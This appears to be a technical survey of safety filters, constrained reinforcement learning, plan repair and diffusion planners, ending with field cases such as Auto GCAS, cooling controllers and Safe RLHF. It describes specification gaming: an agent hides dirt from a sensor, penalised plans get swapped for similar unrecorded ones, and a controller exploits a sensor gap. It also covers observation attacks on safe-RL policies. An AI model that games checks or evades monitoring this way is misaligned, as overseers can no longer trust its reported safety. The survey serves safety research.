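Oh and colleagues' theorem about perfect filters covers a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. Wu and colleagues extend it to Nash equilibria between two players, which are pairs of policies where neither player can gain by switching alone. If both players have perfect filters and their policies form an equilibrium in the filtered game, then the actions the robots carry out form an equilibrium in the original game when both players are limited to safe policies.

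If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could propose that policy in the filtered game too. A perfect filter doesn't change safe actions, so the player would gain there as well, which contradicts the proof's assumption that the players are at an equilibrium of the filtered game.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- Each player's safe set must work whatever the opponent does, and the game must start inside both sets.
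- The rules must blame exactly one player for each violation.
- Both players must commit to safe play.
- Training must actually reach an equilibrium.

The commitment to safe play matters most against a hostile opponent. A robot that charges recklessly may force a careful one to give way, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the careful robot could lose. The tournament includes some opponents of this kind, but it provides only experimental evidence. The learned filter also let the robot break a safety rule in one game out of ten. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

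### False sensor readings

An opponent can also attack the policy's observations. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) let an attacker slightly alter each sensor reading without changing the real state.

They prove that if breaking the limit would increase the return, the best policy within a cost budget uses the whole budget. If any budget were left, the agent could increase its return by taking slightly more risk. In the earlier example with a careful and a fast policy, the best mixture uses the fast one in 25% of episodes and averages 0.05 crashes, the most the limit allows. If false readings raise that share to 30%, the average rises to 0.06 crashes and the return rises from 70 to 72. Someone who monitors only the return would therefore see an improvement even though the attack has broken the limit.

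Liu and colleagues therefore tested an attack that picks the false reading leading to the highest predicted reward, and another that picks the one leading to the highest predicted cost. In a task that rewards a simulated car for driving fast but sets a speed limit, both attacks raised the average cost of PPO-Lagrangian policies from 0.16 to 184 and the return from 561 to 625. An attack that only tried to change the car's actions as much as possible in risky states raised the cost to just 3.7. An attack can also lower the return, which makes the problem easier to notice. When the car had to drive in a circle, the reward-seeking attack raised the cost from 1.3 to 89 but lowered the return from 447 to 296.

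These policies had almost no violations before the attack, so a fully used budget can't be the whole explanation. The car is probably also close to a physical limit, because it gets more reward by driving just below the maximum speed, and a small error is then enough to push it over that limit.

Liu and colleagues bound the extra cost that one false reading can cause by

2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the size of the change, L measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its observations, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and C is the maximum cost per step. A policy can lower this bound by reacting more smoothly or by staying further from danger. With γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99C and the first is at most C, so the bound gives much more credit for smoothness.

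Training against the same attacks kept the average cost under attack at or below 0.04 for the car with the speed limit, and lowered its normal return by about 10%. In the circle task, it reduced the cost under attack to at most 9, but the return fell by about 40%.

These attackers could use the policy's own networks. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, showed that an attack can work without them. Their attacker started with 20 recordings of safe behaviour and practised in a similar environment. It learned to imitate the policy, predict motion and estimate what the policy seemed to avoid, then used all three to plan false readings. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average cost from 0.01 to as much as 11.93, while the return fell by only 4%.

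The attack also worked on a small wheeled robot that Fan and colleagues had trained with PPO-Lagrangian. Under attack, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 with random changes of the same size, so random testing would have missed the weakness. The researchers altered the data after the camera had processed the image, so a real attacker would first have to break into the robot's perception software.

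Fan and colleagues' results on defences partly contradict Liu and colleagues'. On a drone task, policies trained against attacks did worse under the new attack than the undefended policy, with costs of 108 to 210 instead of 66. A version trained to react similarly to nearby observations had no violations, but its normal return was 553 instead of 1,137. Fan and colleagues tested only one policy for each defence and task, so the ranking is uncertain.

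Slower driving also gave some protection. The slower policies earned about 7% to 15% less return and had no violations under small and medium attacks. Under the largest attack, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

A safety filter with its own reliable sensor would still block unsafe actions when the policy sees false readings, but a filter that uses the same false readings may not. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, but the filter reads 12 m. The filter allows accelerations up to about 1.40 m/s². After one second at that acceleration, the car is 5.3 m from the wall at 5.4 m/s and needs 7.3 m to stop.

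### How training finds the errors

The touchdown results show no sign that policies learn to exploit a fixed filter's errors, although training behind the filter gives them many chances to do so. Policies trained behind the filter were safe in 90.0% of symmetric games, and those given the filter only at deployment were safe in 84.3% to 91.5%. But a violation also loses the game, so a policy gains little by exploiting the filter's errors. The risk is greater in tasks that reward unsafe behaviour.

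A planner that picks the option with the lowest estimated cost will tend to underestimate that option's true cost, even if its safety estimates are right on average. Suppose ten manoeuvres each have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The planner will pick a manoeuvre estimated at 0.5 unless all ten estimates are too high, which happens about once in a thousand times. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in planners that use learned models.

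In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost critic's predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes for two constrained training methods, CPO and the PID version of Lagrangian training. In several tasks, the predictions were consistently too low during training, so the agent was drawn to dangerous states that looked safe. Their remedy stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds a cost to similar ones. This reduced violations while keeping returns about the same, but the agent has to enter some unsafe states first.

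An agent that keeps training its cost critic can at least learn from such mistakes, because it experiences the real cost. A filter that stays fixed can't. Learned filters have several sources of error:

- **Imagined escapes.** Some filters learn inside a world model, which is a learned simulator. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the simulated robot sometimes jumped from a failure straight to a safe state. The filter then rated the actions leading to that failure as safe.
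- **Missing actions.** According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a safety critic often trains only on cautious actions, such as never grasping a bag. At deployment it has to judge a robot that drags the bag across a table.
- **Lost information.** A filter that works on compressed images may receive the same code for a safe state and an unsafe one. It must then accept both or refuse both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three designs and found that a separate encoder for safety reduced this overlap the most. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

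*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the world model's predictions stop matching what the robot observes. The filter can detect unfamiliar situations, but only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the compressed code leaves out a hazard, the prediction and the observation may still match.

Lagrangian methods have a similar problem when the agent trains in a world model. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, set the multiplier from the cost of real episodes rather than simulated ones. If the model predicts only half the crashes in the two-policy example, a multiplier based on simulated crashes lets the real crash rate reach twice the limit, as the faulty sensor did. A multiplier based on real crashes rises to about 400 instead of 200, and the average crash rate returns to 0.05. But if the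 model predicts no crashes, the multiplier keeps rising without changing the agent's choice, because the predicted cost it multiplies is zero.

A heavy penalty can also ruin performance. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams in the video game StarCraft, with limits on lost units. Their method met only 5 of 12 nonzero limits, and no method they tested met a limit of zero with the same amount of real experience. When they fixed the penalty multiplier at five times the level that gives lost units and reward equal weight, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

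### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how an AI system can switch to a similar bad plan when designers forbid bad behaviour one case at a time. In its example, a system that aims to make people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise this, so it switches to cocaine, then to a drug that isn't on their list, then to paying other people to administer heroin. Plans similar to the forbidden one usually score highly for the same reason it did.

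The argument applies when a system searches for anything that achieves its goal, when nobody can list all the bad options, and when the designers can't define exactly what they value. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them plays the same role.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a case almost as simple. A simulated robot earned reward when a sensor detected less dirt. It learned to cover two patches with a rug and put none in the bin. Osei then penalised both covering dirt and still carrying it at the end. Under the new policy, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, but was still carrying a third. Penalising only covering would have left carrying as another way to fool the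 sensor.

In this small world, every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands. If the designer allows at most K penalised events, the number of deliveries is therefore at least the sensor's count minus K. Osei proved this bound but didn't train an agent with such a cap. The experiment used a single layout, and the improved agent also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

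The argument applies directly to Lagrange multipliers. They penalize recorded harm, so the agent can do better by finding a similar policy whose harm goes unrecorded. Whether the argument applies to masks depends on how the designer builds them. A mask that removes known bad actions one by one leaves similar actions available. For example, Shperberg and colleagues' table of catastrophic actions forbids only exact matches.

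If a mask allows only actions proven safe, every allowed action has been checked, including those closest to the blocked ones. When the car proposes +2 m/s², the nearest allowed action is 0.745 m/s², which is safe because the calculation covers its consequences. A projection filter replaces a blocked action with the nearest allowed one, so even a small error in the boundary can lead it to choose an unsafe action. Arbital likewise recommends that AI systems work within a set of approved strategies, though such a set covers only the harms its designers considered. For example, the car's safe set prevents it from hitting the wall, but full braking might cause a collision with the car behind.

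In the comments on the article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of the argument but doubted that sensible designers would build a system that maximises an explicit goal with a list of exceptions. The reply was that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway. Christiano's objection offers little reassurance about the methods in this report, because reinforcement learning agents already maximise an explicit reward.

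*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that the system should learn the general rule behind its restrictions. A cleaning robot that may not break white vases or blue vases should infer that it may not break any vases. One commenter objected that the simplest rule isn't always the intended one. For example, if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that the button itself matters. The author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

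### Margins, adversaries and verified models

A safety margin can prevent the selection effect if it is large enough. With the ten manoeuvres, adding 0.5 to every estimate ensures that none is below the true cost. But designers rarely know the largest possible error. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) estimates it by training several cost critics and adding a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions to the average. If the average is 0.04 crashes, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the multiple is 2, the agent treats the cost as 0.06 and rejects a policy that would otherwise meet a limit of 0.05. The margin therefore leaves fewer policies to choose from. The method also fails if all the critics miss the same danger, because their predictions are then similar and the margin is small.

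*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead raises the predicted cost of any action that is unsafe or missing from the training data. *FAITH* combines a margin with practice runs of its backup policy to expose the critic to less familiar states. On a simulated humanoid walking near a protected area, it reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return achieved without a filter. The paper describes its safety estimate as practical, not as a formal certificate.

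Training a filter against an adversary directly targets the filter's weak points, but covers only the attacks the adversary finds. Wu and colleagues didn't test a filter trained without an adversary, so their results don't show how much the adversarial training helped.

A verified model offers the strongest protection, because the optimiser can get an unsafe action past the check only if the model or the definition of harm is wrong. The agents that Krasowski and colleagues trained with verified safe sets never broke the safety rule, whichever learning algorithm was used, but the tasks were small. The touchdown robot observes 62 quantities and controls 12 joints, far too many for the standard grid calculation, so Wu and colleagues had to use a learned filter instead.

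## Planning: correcting a finished plan or planning under the constraint

A filter corrects one action at a time, usually while the machine is moving. A planner first drafts a whole sequence of actions, and an unsafe draft harms no one if a check catches it before the machine carries it out. The correction can also change many steps at once, including early ones that are harmless by themselves.

Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall and the planner drafts a plan to coast at 4 m/s. A check of the whole plan shows that the car would hit the wall after 2.5 seconds. The planner can keep the draft for 1.5 seconds and then brake fully, or brake at only 0.8 m/s² from the start. Either plan stops the car exactly at the wall. A perfect filter would produce only the late, hard braking, because it leaves coasting unchanged for as long as coasting is safe.

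This advantage depends on having time to plan. If the car keeps coasting while the planner works, a correction that takes longer than 1.5 seconds comes too late.

### Repairing an old plan or making a new one

In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) compared the worst-case computing effort of changing an existing plan with that of making a new one, and found no provable gain from reuse. An old plan may contain nothing useful, in which case changing it amounts to planning from scratch. If the planner must also keep as much of the old plan as possible, the task can be strictly harder than making a new plan.

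Plan repair can be easier in typical cases. In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared repair with replanning experimentally. Their repair method produced plans closer to the original, a property they called stability, and it could also be faster. Stability is useful when people have already checked a plan or begun to rely on it. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) gives military operations and warehouses as examples of settings where outside events or other agents' actions can make a plan fail partway through.

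But a stable repair isn't necessarily cautious. For the coasting car, the repair that follows the draft for longest has the car brake at the last possible moment. On the wet road from the earlier examples, the car then needs 5.3 m to stop but has only 4 m.

### Repair operators in evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate plans, changes and combines them at random, and keeps those that score best. Designers can have it discard every unsafe candidate, which confines the search to safe plans, or add a repair operator that makes each unsafe candidate safe before the algorithm scores it.

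Discarding unsafe candidates becomes wasteful when plans are long. If each step of a 20-step plan has an independent 80% chance of being safe after random changes, only about 1% of candidates are safe at every step.

Discarding unsafe candidates can also trap the search. In the earlier example with one setting, values between 6 and 8 were unsafe and the best value was 9. Suppose each random change moves the setting by at most 1.5. From 6, the search can get no further than 7.5, which it has to discard. A repair operator moves 7.5 to the nearest safe value, 8, and the next change can reach 9. But this repair works only if 8 is already known to be safe, whereas SafeOpt has to find this out through real tests.

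The designer must also decide whether the repaired version replaces the original candidate. If it does, every candidate between 7 and 8 becomes 8, and the population loses variety. If the original stays and receives the repaired version's score, the population keeps its variety, but all these candidates score the same, which is the same problem as action aliasing.

### The last moment to obey a traffic rule

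*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that repairs a car's planned trajectory when it would break a traffic rule. The program runs between the ordinary planner and the car's controller, so the rules don't have to be built into the planner.

The method relies on two times. The time-to-violation is when the plan first breaks the rule. The time-to-comply is the latest moment before that when the car can still leave the plan and obey the rule. For the coasting car, they are 2.5 and 1.5 seconds. The program keeps the plan up to the time-to-comply and replaces the rest:

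1. It splits the rule into smaller statements, and a logic solver picks a combination that would satisfy the rule. The solver starts with the statements that look easiest to change.
2. It estimates the time-to-comply by trying a few simple manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering. Since it can't try everything, the estimate may be earlier than the true value.
3. It calculates a set that contains every state the car can reach from that moment while obeying the rule. If the set is empty, the solver tries another combination.
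4. An optimiser finds a smooth trajectory inside the set. The program returns this trajectory only if a final check confirms that it obeys the rule.

In one example, a car's plan would take it across a stop line at 3 seconds without stopping. The solver's first combination depended on where the car had already been, which no manoeuvre could change. The second required the car to stay behind the line, which it could do by starting to brake as late as 2.4 seconds into the plan.

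Lin and colleagues compared repair with two programs that replan the whole trajectory. One solves an optimisation problem in which yes-or-no variables represent the rules, and the other tests a large sample of candidate trajectories. The table gives success rates over 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic, with the computing time for one example in brackets.

| Rules broken | Repair | Replanning by optimisation | Replanning by sampling |
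|---|---|---|---|
| Several motorway rules | 98.5% (127 ms) | 97.7% (1,708 ms) | 98.4% (1,408 ms) |
| Stop line | 98.9% (88 ms) | 69.7% (699 ms) | 67.0% (218 ms) |
| Giving way at a junction | 75.0% (193 ms) | 33.3% (2,401 ms) | 32.4% (1,812 ms) |

The replanners failed partly because of their design. The optimiser modelled the area where two lanes cross as a polygon larger than the real area, which often left no solution. In the junction example, the sampler found no solution among its first 270 candidates and needed 5,508 to find one. Better replanners might close much of the gap.

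A fairer test of repair itself is to run the same program but replace the plan from the start. Replacing the whole plan took 179 ms, compared with 120 ms for repair, under the motorway rules, and 115 ms compared with 91 ms for the stop line. For giving way, it was faster than repair, at 117 ms compared with 181 ms, because repair needed a long search to find the time-to-comply. Keeping the start of the plan therefore explains only a small part of the advantage over the two replanners. The reachable sets mattered more. When Lin and colleagues replaced them with a random tree search, the motorway and stop-line times rose to 428 and 492 ms, and the junction cases always exceeded the one-second limit.

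The researchers also installed the program in a Volkswagen van whose planner ignored traffic rules. The van stopped at a marked line as required, but it waited about 5 seconds instead of 3 because processing the sensor data slowed the repair program.

The final check covers only what the program predicts. In simulator tests, the program assumed that other vehicles would keep their current acceleration, so a trajectory that passed the check could still become unsafe if another driver braked suddenly. Lin and colleagues also consider a fail-safe trajectory essential for cases where repair finds no solution.

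### Constraints inside a diffusion planner

A diffusion planner uses a neural network trained to remove random noise that has been added to example trajectories. To make a plan, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a trajectory is left. This trajectory resembles the examples, so it may run through an obstacle that they didn't contain.

Designers can correct the finished trajectory or every intermediate draft. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, do the latter. Each update is

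x ← P(x + γ·s(x) + √(2γ)·ε),

where x is the whole draft, s(x) is the direction in which the network expects more realistic trajectories, γ is the step size and ε is fresh noise. P replaces the result with the closest draft that satisfies the constraints. It works like single-action projection, but on all the steps of the plan together.

The tests used two maps with obstacles that were absent from the training data. The comparison model received the obstacles' positions as input, and one version of it also passed its finished path to an optimisation solver.

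| Method | Safe paths, map 1 | Safe paths, map 2 | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle positions as input | 77.1% | 53.3% | 0.56 s |
| The same, with a solver at the end | 77.1% | 53.3% | 106 s |
| Projection after every update | 100% | 100% | 383 s |

The final solver took almost two minutes and did not raise the success rate. A single projection at the end of Christopher and colleagues' own model didn't help either. Projecting after every update made all the paths safe and kept their average length similar (2.21 compared with 2.08 on the first map, and 2.05 compared with 2.09 on the second). The running time with projection is an upper bound, because the projection code was not optimised and ran on CPUs. The method's guarantee covers only convex constraints, and obstacles usually make the constraints non-convex, so the 100% safety rate is an experimental result.

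*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a control barrier function instead. Such a function normally limits how fast a moving machine may approach danger, but here it limits how the draft plan may change from one denoising step to the next. The draft starts as noise and usually breaks the constraint, so the barrier function requires the violation to shrink at each step. A quadratic program finds the change that meets this requirement and is closest to the one the network produced. If the violation shrinks by 10% per step, a point that begins 1 m inside an obstacle is about 5 mm inside after 50 steps.

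In a maze, correction improved the worst safety margin from about −0.98 to almost exactly zero. The average score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, but scores varied so much that the size of the loss is uncertain. Each denoising step took about 0.107 seconds instead of 0.007, or roughly 27 seconds instead of 2 for 256 steps. With a robot arm, correction raised the average reward from 0.65 to 0.93, possibly because the limits kept the arm's joints from colliding.

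### When the final correction comes too late

Suppose an obstacle blocks the middle of a road, from 1 m left to 1 m right of the centre line. A draft path has three points within the obstacle's width, at 0.2 m left, 0 m and 0.2 m right. Moving each point to its nearest safe position puts the first 1 m to the left and the last 1 m to the right. Every point is now safe, but the path connecting them goes through the obstacle.

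A solver that checks the whole path has to move all three points to the same side. Many solvers improve a draft through small changes, which here pull the first point left and the last one right. The solver can get stuck even though there is a safe path on each side. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence on the starting draft in robot planning, where a poor diffusion draft can prevent the optimiser from finding a safe plan. Its method therefore runs the optimiser at every denoising step.

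A final correction can satisfy the constraint and still give a poor plan. Trupin and Xue (2026), in *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling*, call such results "feasible but wrong". Each denoising step depends on the current draft, so once a draft has entered an obstacle, the network develops the rest of the path around that mistake. The final correction moves the path out of the obstacle without redoing those steps. After an early correction, the network can use the remaining steps to adapt the rest of the path to the chosen side of the obstacle.

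Correcting every draft has its own drawback, because early drafts are mostly noise. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) found that forcing early drafts to obey a robot's dynamics made them unlike anything the network had seen in training, and the final trajectories were less smooth. *Integration Matters* (2026) also warns of this distortion and adds that projection works only if designers can write the constraints as formulas in advance.

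Trupin and Xue correct only the drafts that stray furthest from the safe set, using thresholds set on earlier runs. They tested this on Christopher and colleagues' planner with a quarter of the usual corrections (projections onto the safe set). Evenly spaced corrections achieved 51.4% of the benefit of correcting every draft, and the selective schedule achieved 71.2%. "Benefit" here means how closely the drafts followed those of the fully corrected version, not how many collisions each schedule prevented. The selective schedule can miss small violations that later steps amplify.

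Other planners adjust the strength of the correction. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) raises the penalties and the projection effort when violations persist, and saves computation when they are small. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) offers Lagrangian versions of the denoising process as well as projection. In the Lagrangian versions, the multiplier sets the penalty for violations in a draft plan, before the machine moves.

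Early corrections cause a different problem in SafeDiffuser. Once a point in the draft is safe, the barrier condition never lets it become unsafe again, so a point that lands on the wrong side of an obstacle can't cross to the correct side. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. Two of the three versions of SafeDiffuser avoid it by allowing violations in early drafts and tightening the constraint towards the end.

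### Changing sides from one plan to the next

Robots usually carry out only the first part of a plan before making a new one, so a planner can send the robot left around an obstacle at one step and right at the next. Even if each plan is safe by itself, the robot may make no progress or run out of room.

*P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026) addresses this by keeping a population of plans. At each step, the method adds some noise to the old plans, removes it using the latest observation, and favours plans with small violations. The constraints affect only which plans survive, as in an evolutionary search without a repair operator. DiRecT solves a constrained optimisation problem in the second half of denoising. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached its goal without a violation.

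| Method | Cluttered field | Narrow maze | Blocked maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint handling | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Projection during denoising | 46 | 91 | 11 |
| SafeDiffuser | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| DiRecT | 28 | 98 | 12 |
| New population at every step | 48 | 51 | 0 |
| P3 | 99 | 85 | 21 |

In the cluttered field, each plan covered only eight steps, too few to get past the forbidden areas. The projection method switched sides 12.4 times per episode, compared with 7.7 for P3. In the narrow maze, a plan of 64 steps covered all the obstacles, and correcting a single plan worked well. In the blocked maze, the only safe route was a detour that the network rarely generated. No method succeeded in more than 24% of trials there, because small corrections to the direct route don't turn it into the detour.

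Keeping old plans helps when safe routes are rare. If one new plan in 100 takes the safe route, a planner that starts over at each step needs 69 new plans every time for an even chance of finding it. But keeping one old plan isn't enough. In a separate test in the cluttered field, the robot succeeded in 6% of trials with one retained plan, 35% with 16 new plans and 99% with 16 retained plans.

P3 was also faster, taking 93 ms per step in the narrow maze, compared with 467 ms for DiRecT and 27 seconds for projection. Simsir and colleagues adapted the other methods to their own models, so different implementations of those methods might do better. SafeDiffuser's low scores don't contradict its original results, which measured the safety of the plan rather than whether the robot reached its goal safely.

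Selecting among plans doesn't guarantee that any of them is safe. P3 carries out the plan with the smallest violation, even if that violation is above zero. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot using P3 entered the forbidden area in 29% of episodes, compared with 38% for new populations of the same size. Lin and colleagues' program would reject a plan that violates the constraint at its final check, but the robot would then need a fail-safe trajectory to follow.

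## Evidence from aircraft, cooling plants and language models

In a simulator, researchers can run the same task with and without a safeguard. Operators of real systems can rarely do this, so they usually don't know what would have happened otherwise. Their records also tend to list accidents and confirmed rescues but omit many near misses.

### A safety filter for fighter pilots

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014. It is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, for example when they lose consciousness or become disoriented. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

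Here the pilot is the policy, and Auto GCAS is a safety filter that uses action replacement. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position. It starts an automatic recovery at the last instant before a collision becomes unavoidable.

The timing works like the car's stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 150 m/s over flat ground, and the recovery slows the descent by 40 m/s every second. The aircraft loses 150²/(2 × 40), or about 281 m, before it levels out. With a margin of 50 m, the system has to act at 331 m, about 2.2 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. If the map puts the ground 80 m too low, the aircraft has only 251 m left when the recovery begins, and it crashes. A margin of 130 m would cover that error, but the system would then interrupt a pilot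 who meant to pull up at 400 m.

The designers made the system interfere as little as possible. Air Combat Command, the Air Force branch responsible for fighters, states that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* ranks avoiding collisions last among the three main requirements. If it is uncertain whether the danger is real or whether acting would help, the system does nothing. Needless activations can distract or disorient pilots, and the system gives no protection if they switch it off.

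*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* measured both sides of this trade-off for a related NASA system, not the one on F-16s. The system prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. On more than 8,000 recorded flights, totaling just over 3,000 hours, it would have activated needlessly in over 30% of the flights, or roughly one flight for every 75 minutes of flying. These activations were especially common near airports, where aircraft approach the ground on purpose.

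Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, possibly because the page is older. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated the higher figure in December 2026 and announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The trade magazine Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy also plans to install it on two types of aircraft.

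In some of these cases, it is fairly clear what would have happened without the system. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit video of the fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot had passed out. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration, possibly in the same incident. Other saves are harder to judge because a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time without help.

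AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but the record is too short to confirm that figure. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 has had no such accident since it received the system. Even so, with 12 successes and no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The count of saves also excludes pilots who pulled up just before the system would have acted, and it does not measure how often the system activated needlessly.

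### A cooling controller with several layers of checks

In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a design that both limits the search and checks the result. Every five minutes, it goes through three steps:

1. Neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature.
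2. The program removes actions it is too uncertain about. From those that satisfy the operators' safety constraints, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
3. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out.

If the system breaks a constraint anyway, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the ordinary rule-based controller at any time.

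The second check helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If each check independently misses 1% of unsafe actions, both miss only one unsafe action in 10,000. But if both rely on the same faulty temperature sensor, they may miss the same actions.

The energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao say they kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. They report that it ran safely, but give no figures for violations, rejected actions or handovers to the old controller.

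The savings are also uncertain because Gamble and Gao measured them against the data centres' past performance, and other conditions may have changed. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that figures from different AI cooling projects aren't always comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% reduction for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in another working data centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the system may only have predicted the effects of actions. Google seems to have kept using the technology, as one of its engineers says in an undated Google podcast, *The One With Data Centers and Peter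 Pellerzi*, that machine learning has helped run the cooling plants for several years.

### A test with a comparison group

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from a university campus and a commercial building. For three months at each site, a learned controller called BCOOLER alternated daily with the usual rule-based controller. The researchers left out the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building.

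BCOOLER's actions had to satisfy 59 constraints, such as the permitted range of water temperatures. The program could check these in advance, so it masked every action that broke one. This cut the candidates from around 10 million to 100,000, which also made the search fast enough to use.

Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, which the program had to predict. It averaged the predictions of ten neural networks, added their standard deviation as a safety margin, and rejected any action for which the result broke a limit. If no action passed, the old controller took over.

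Luo and colleagues considered penalising violations instead, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people running the buildings. A facility manager can easily say whether a situation is acceptable, but not how much energy one degree of overheating is worth.

Hard constraints were also difficult to write down. Some combinations left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that the old controller regularly took, and the researchers worked with the building-management company Trane to relax them.

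BCOOLER met the constraints on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This suggests the savings didn't come from taking more risks. But some limits changed during the trial, which makes the violation counts harder to interpret.

Early networks often made accurate predictions that barely depended on the proposed action, because the old controller had rarely varied its actions and the weather and demand explained most of the data. A filter based on such a network can fail without an obvious warning, since every candidate action gets nearly the same prediction and the filter can't separate safe actions from unsafe ones. The researchers discovered this problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what experts expected.

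The second problem involved two temperature sensors that disagreed by 2°F. The limit of 45°F applied to the sensor with the lower reading, and BCOOLER learned that it could set the other to 47°F without breaking the rule. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a miscalibrated sensor. But if the sensor with the limit had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm without any recorded violation.

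The trials were too short to test each safeguard separately, so they don't show which ones mattered. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a more direct comparison. A controller that first imitated existing behaviour and then had its unsafe actions corrected caused far fewer temperature violations than one trained with penalties in its reward, and still saved substantial power. The imitation may explain part of the difference.

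### Training a language model under a safety constraint

A language model's action is the text it writes, and nobody has equations that determine which texts are harmful. Both constrained training and filtering therefore rely on learned judgements of harm.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The language model is then trained to write answers that score highly. If one score covers both helpfulness and harm, a harmful answer can still score well by being very helpful.

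*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) trains a reward model r on human judgements of helpfulness and a cost model c on separate judgements of harmfulness. It then trains the language model to maximise the average of r while keeping the average of c at or below a limit d. This is a CMDP, which the paper solves with the usual Lagrangian method, updating the language model and the multiplier in turn. The reward and cost models score only complete answers, and a moving average of recent costs determines how the multiplier changes. A further penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its original version, which limits its opportunities to exploit errors in the reward and cost models.

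Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from about 53% to 2.5%. The prompts were fixed, so the result doesn't show how the final model would respond to someone searching for its weaknesses.

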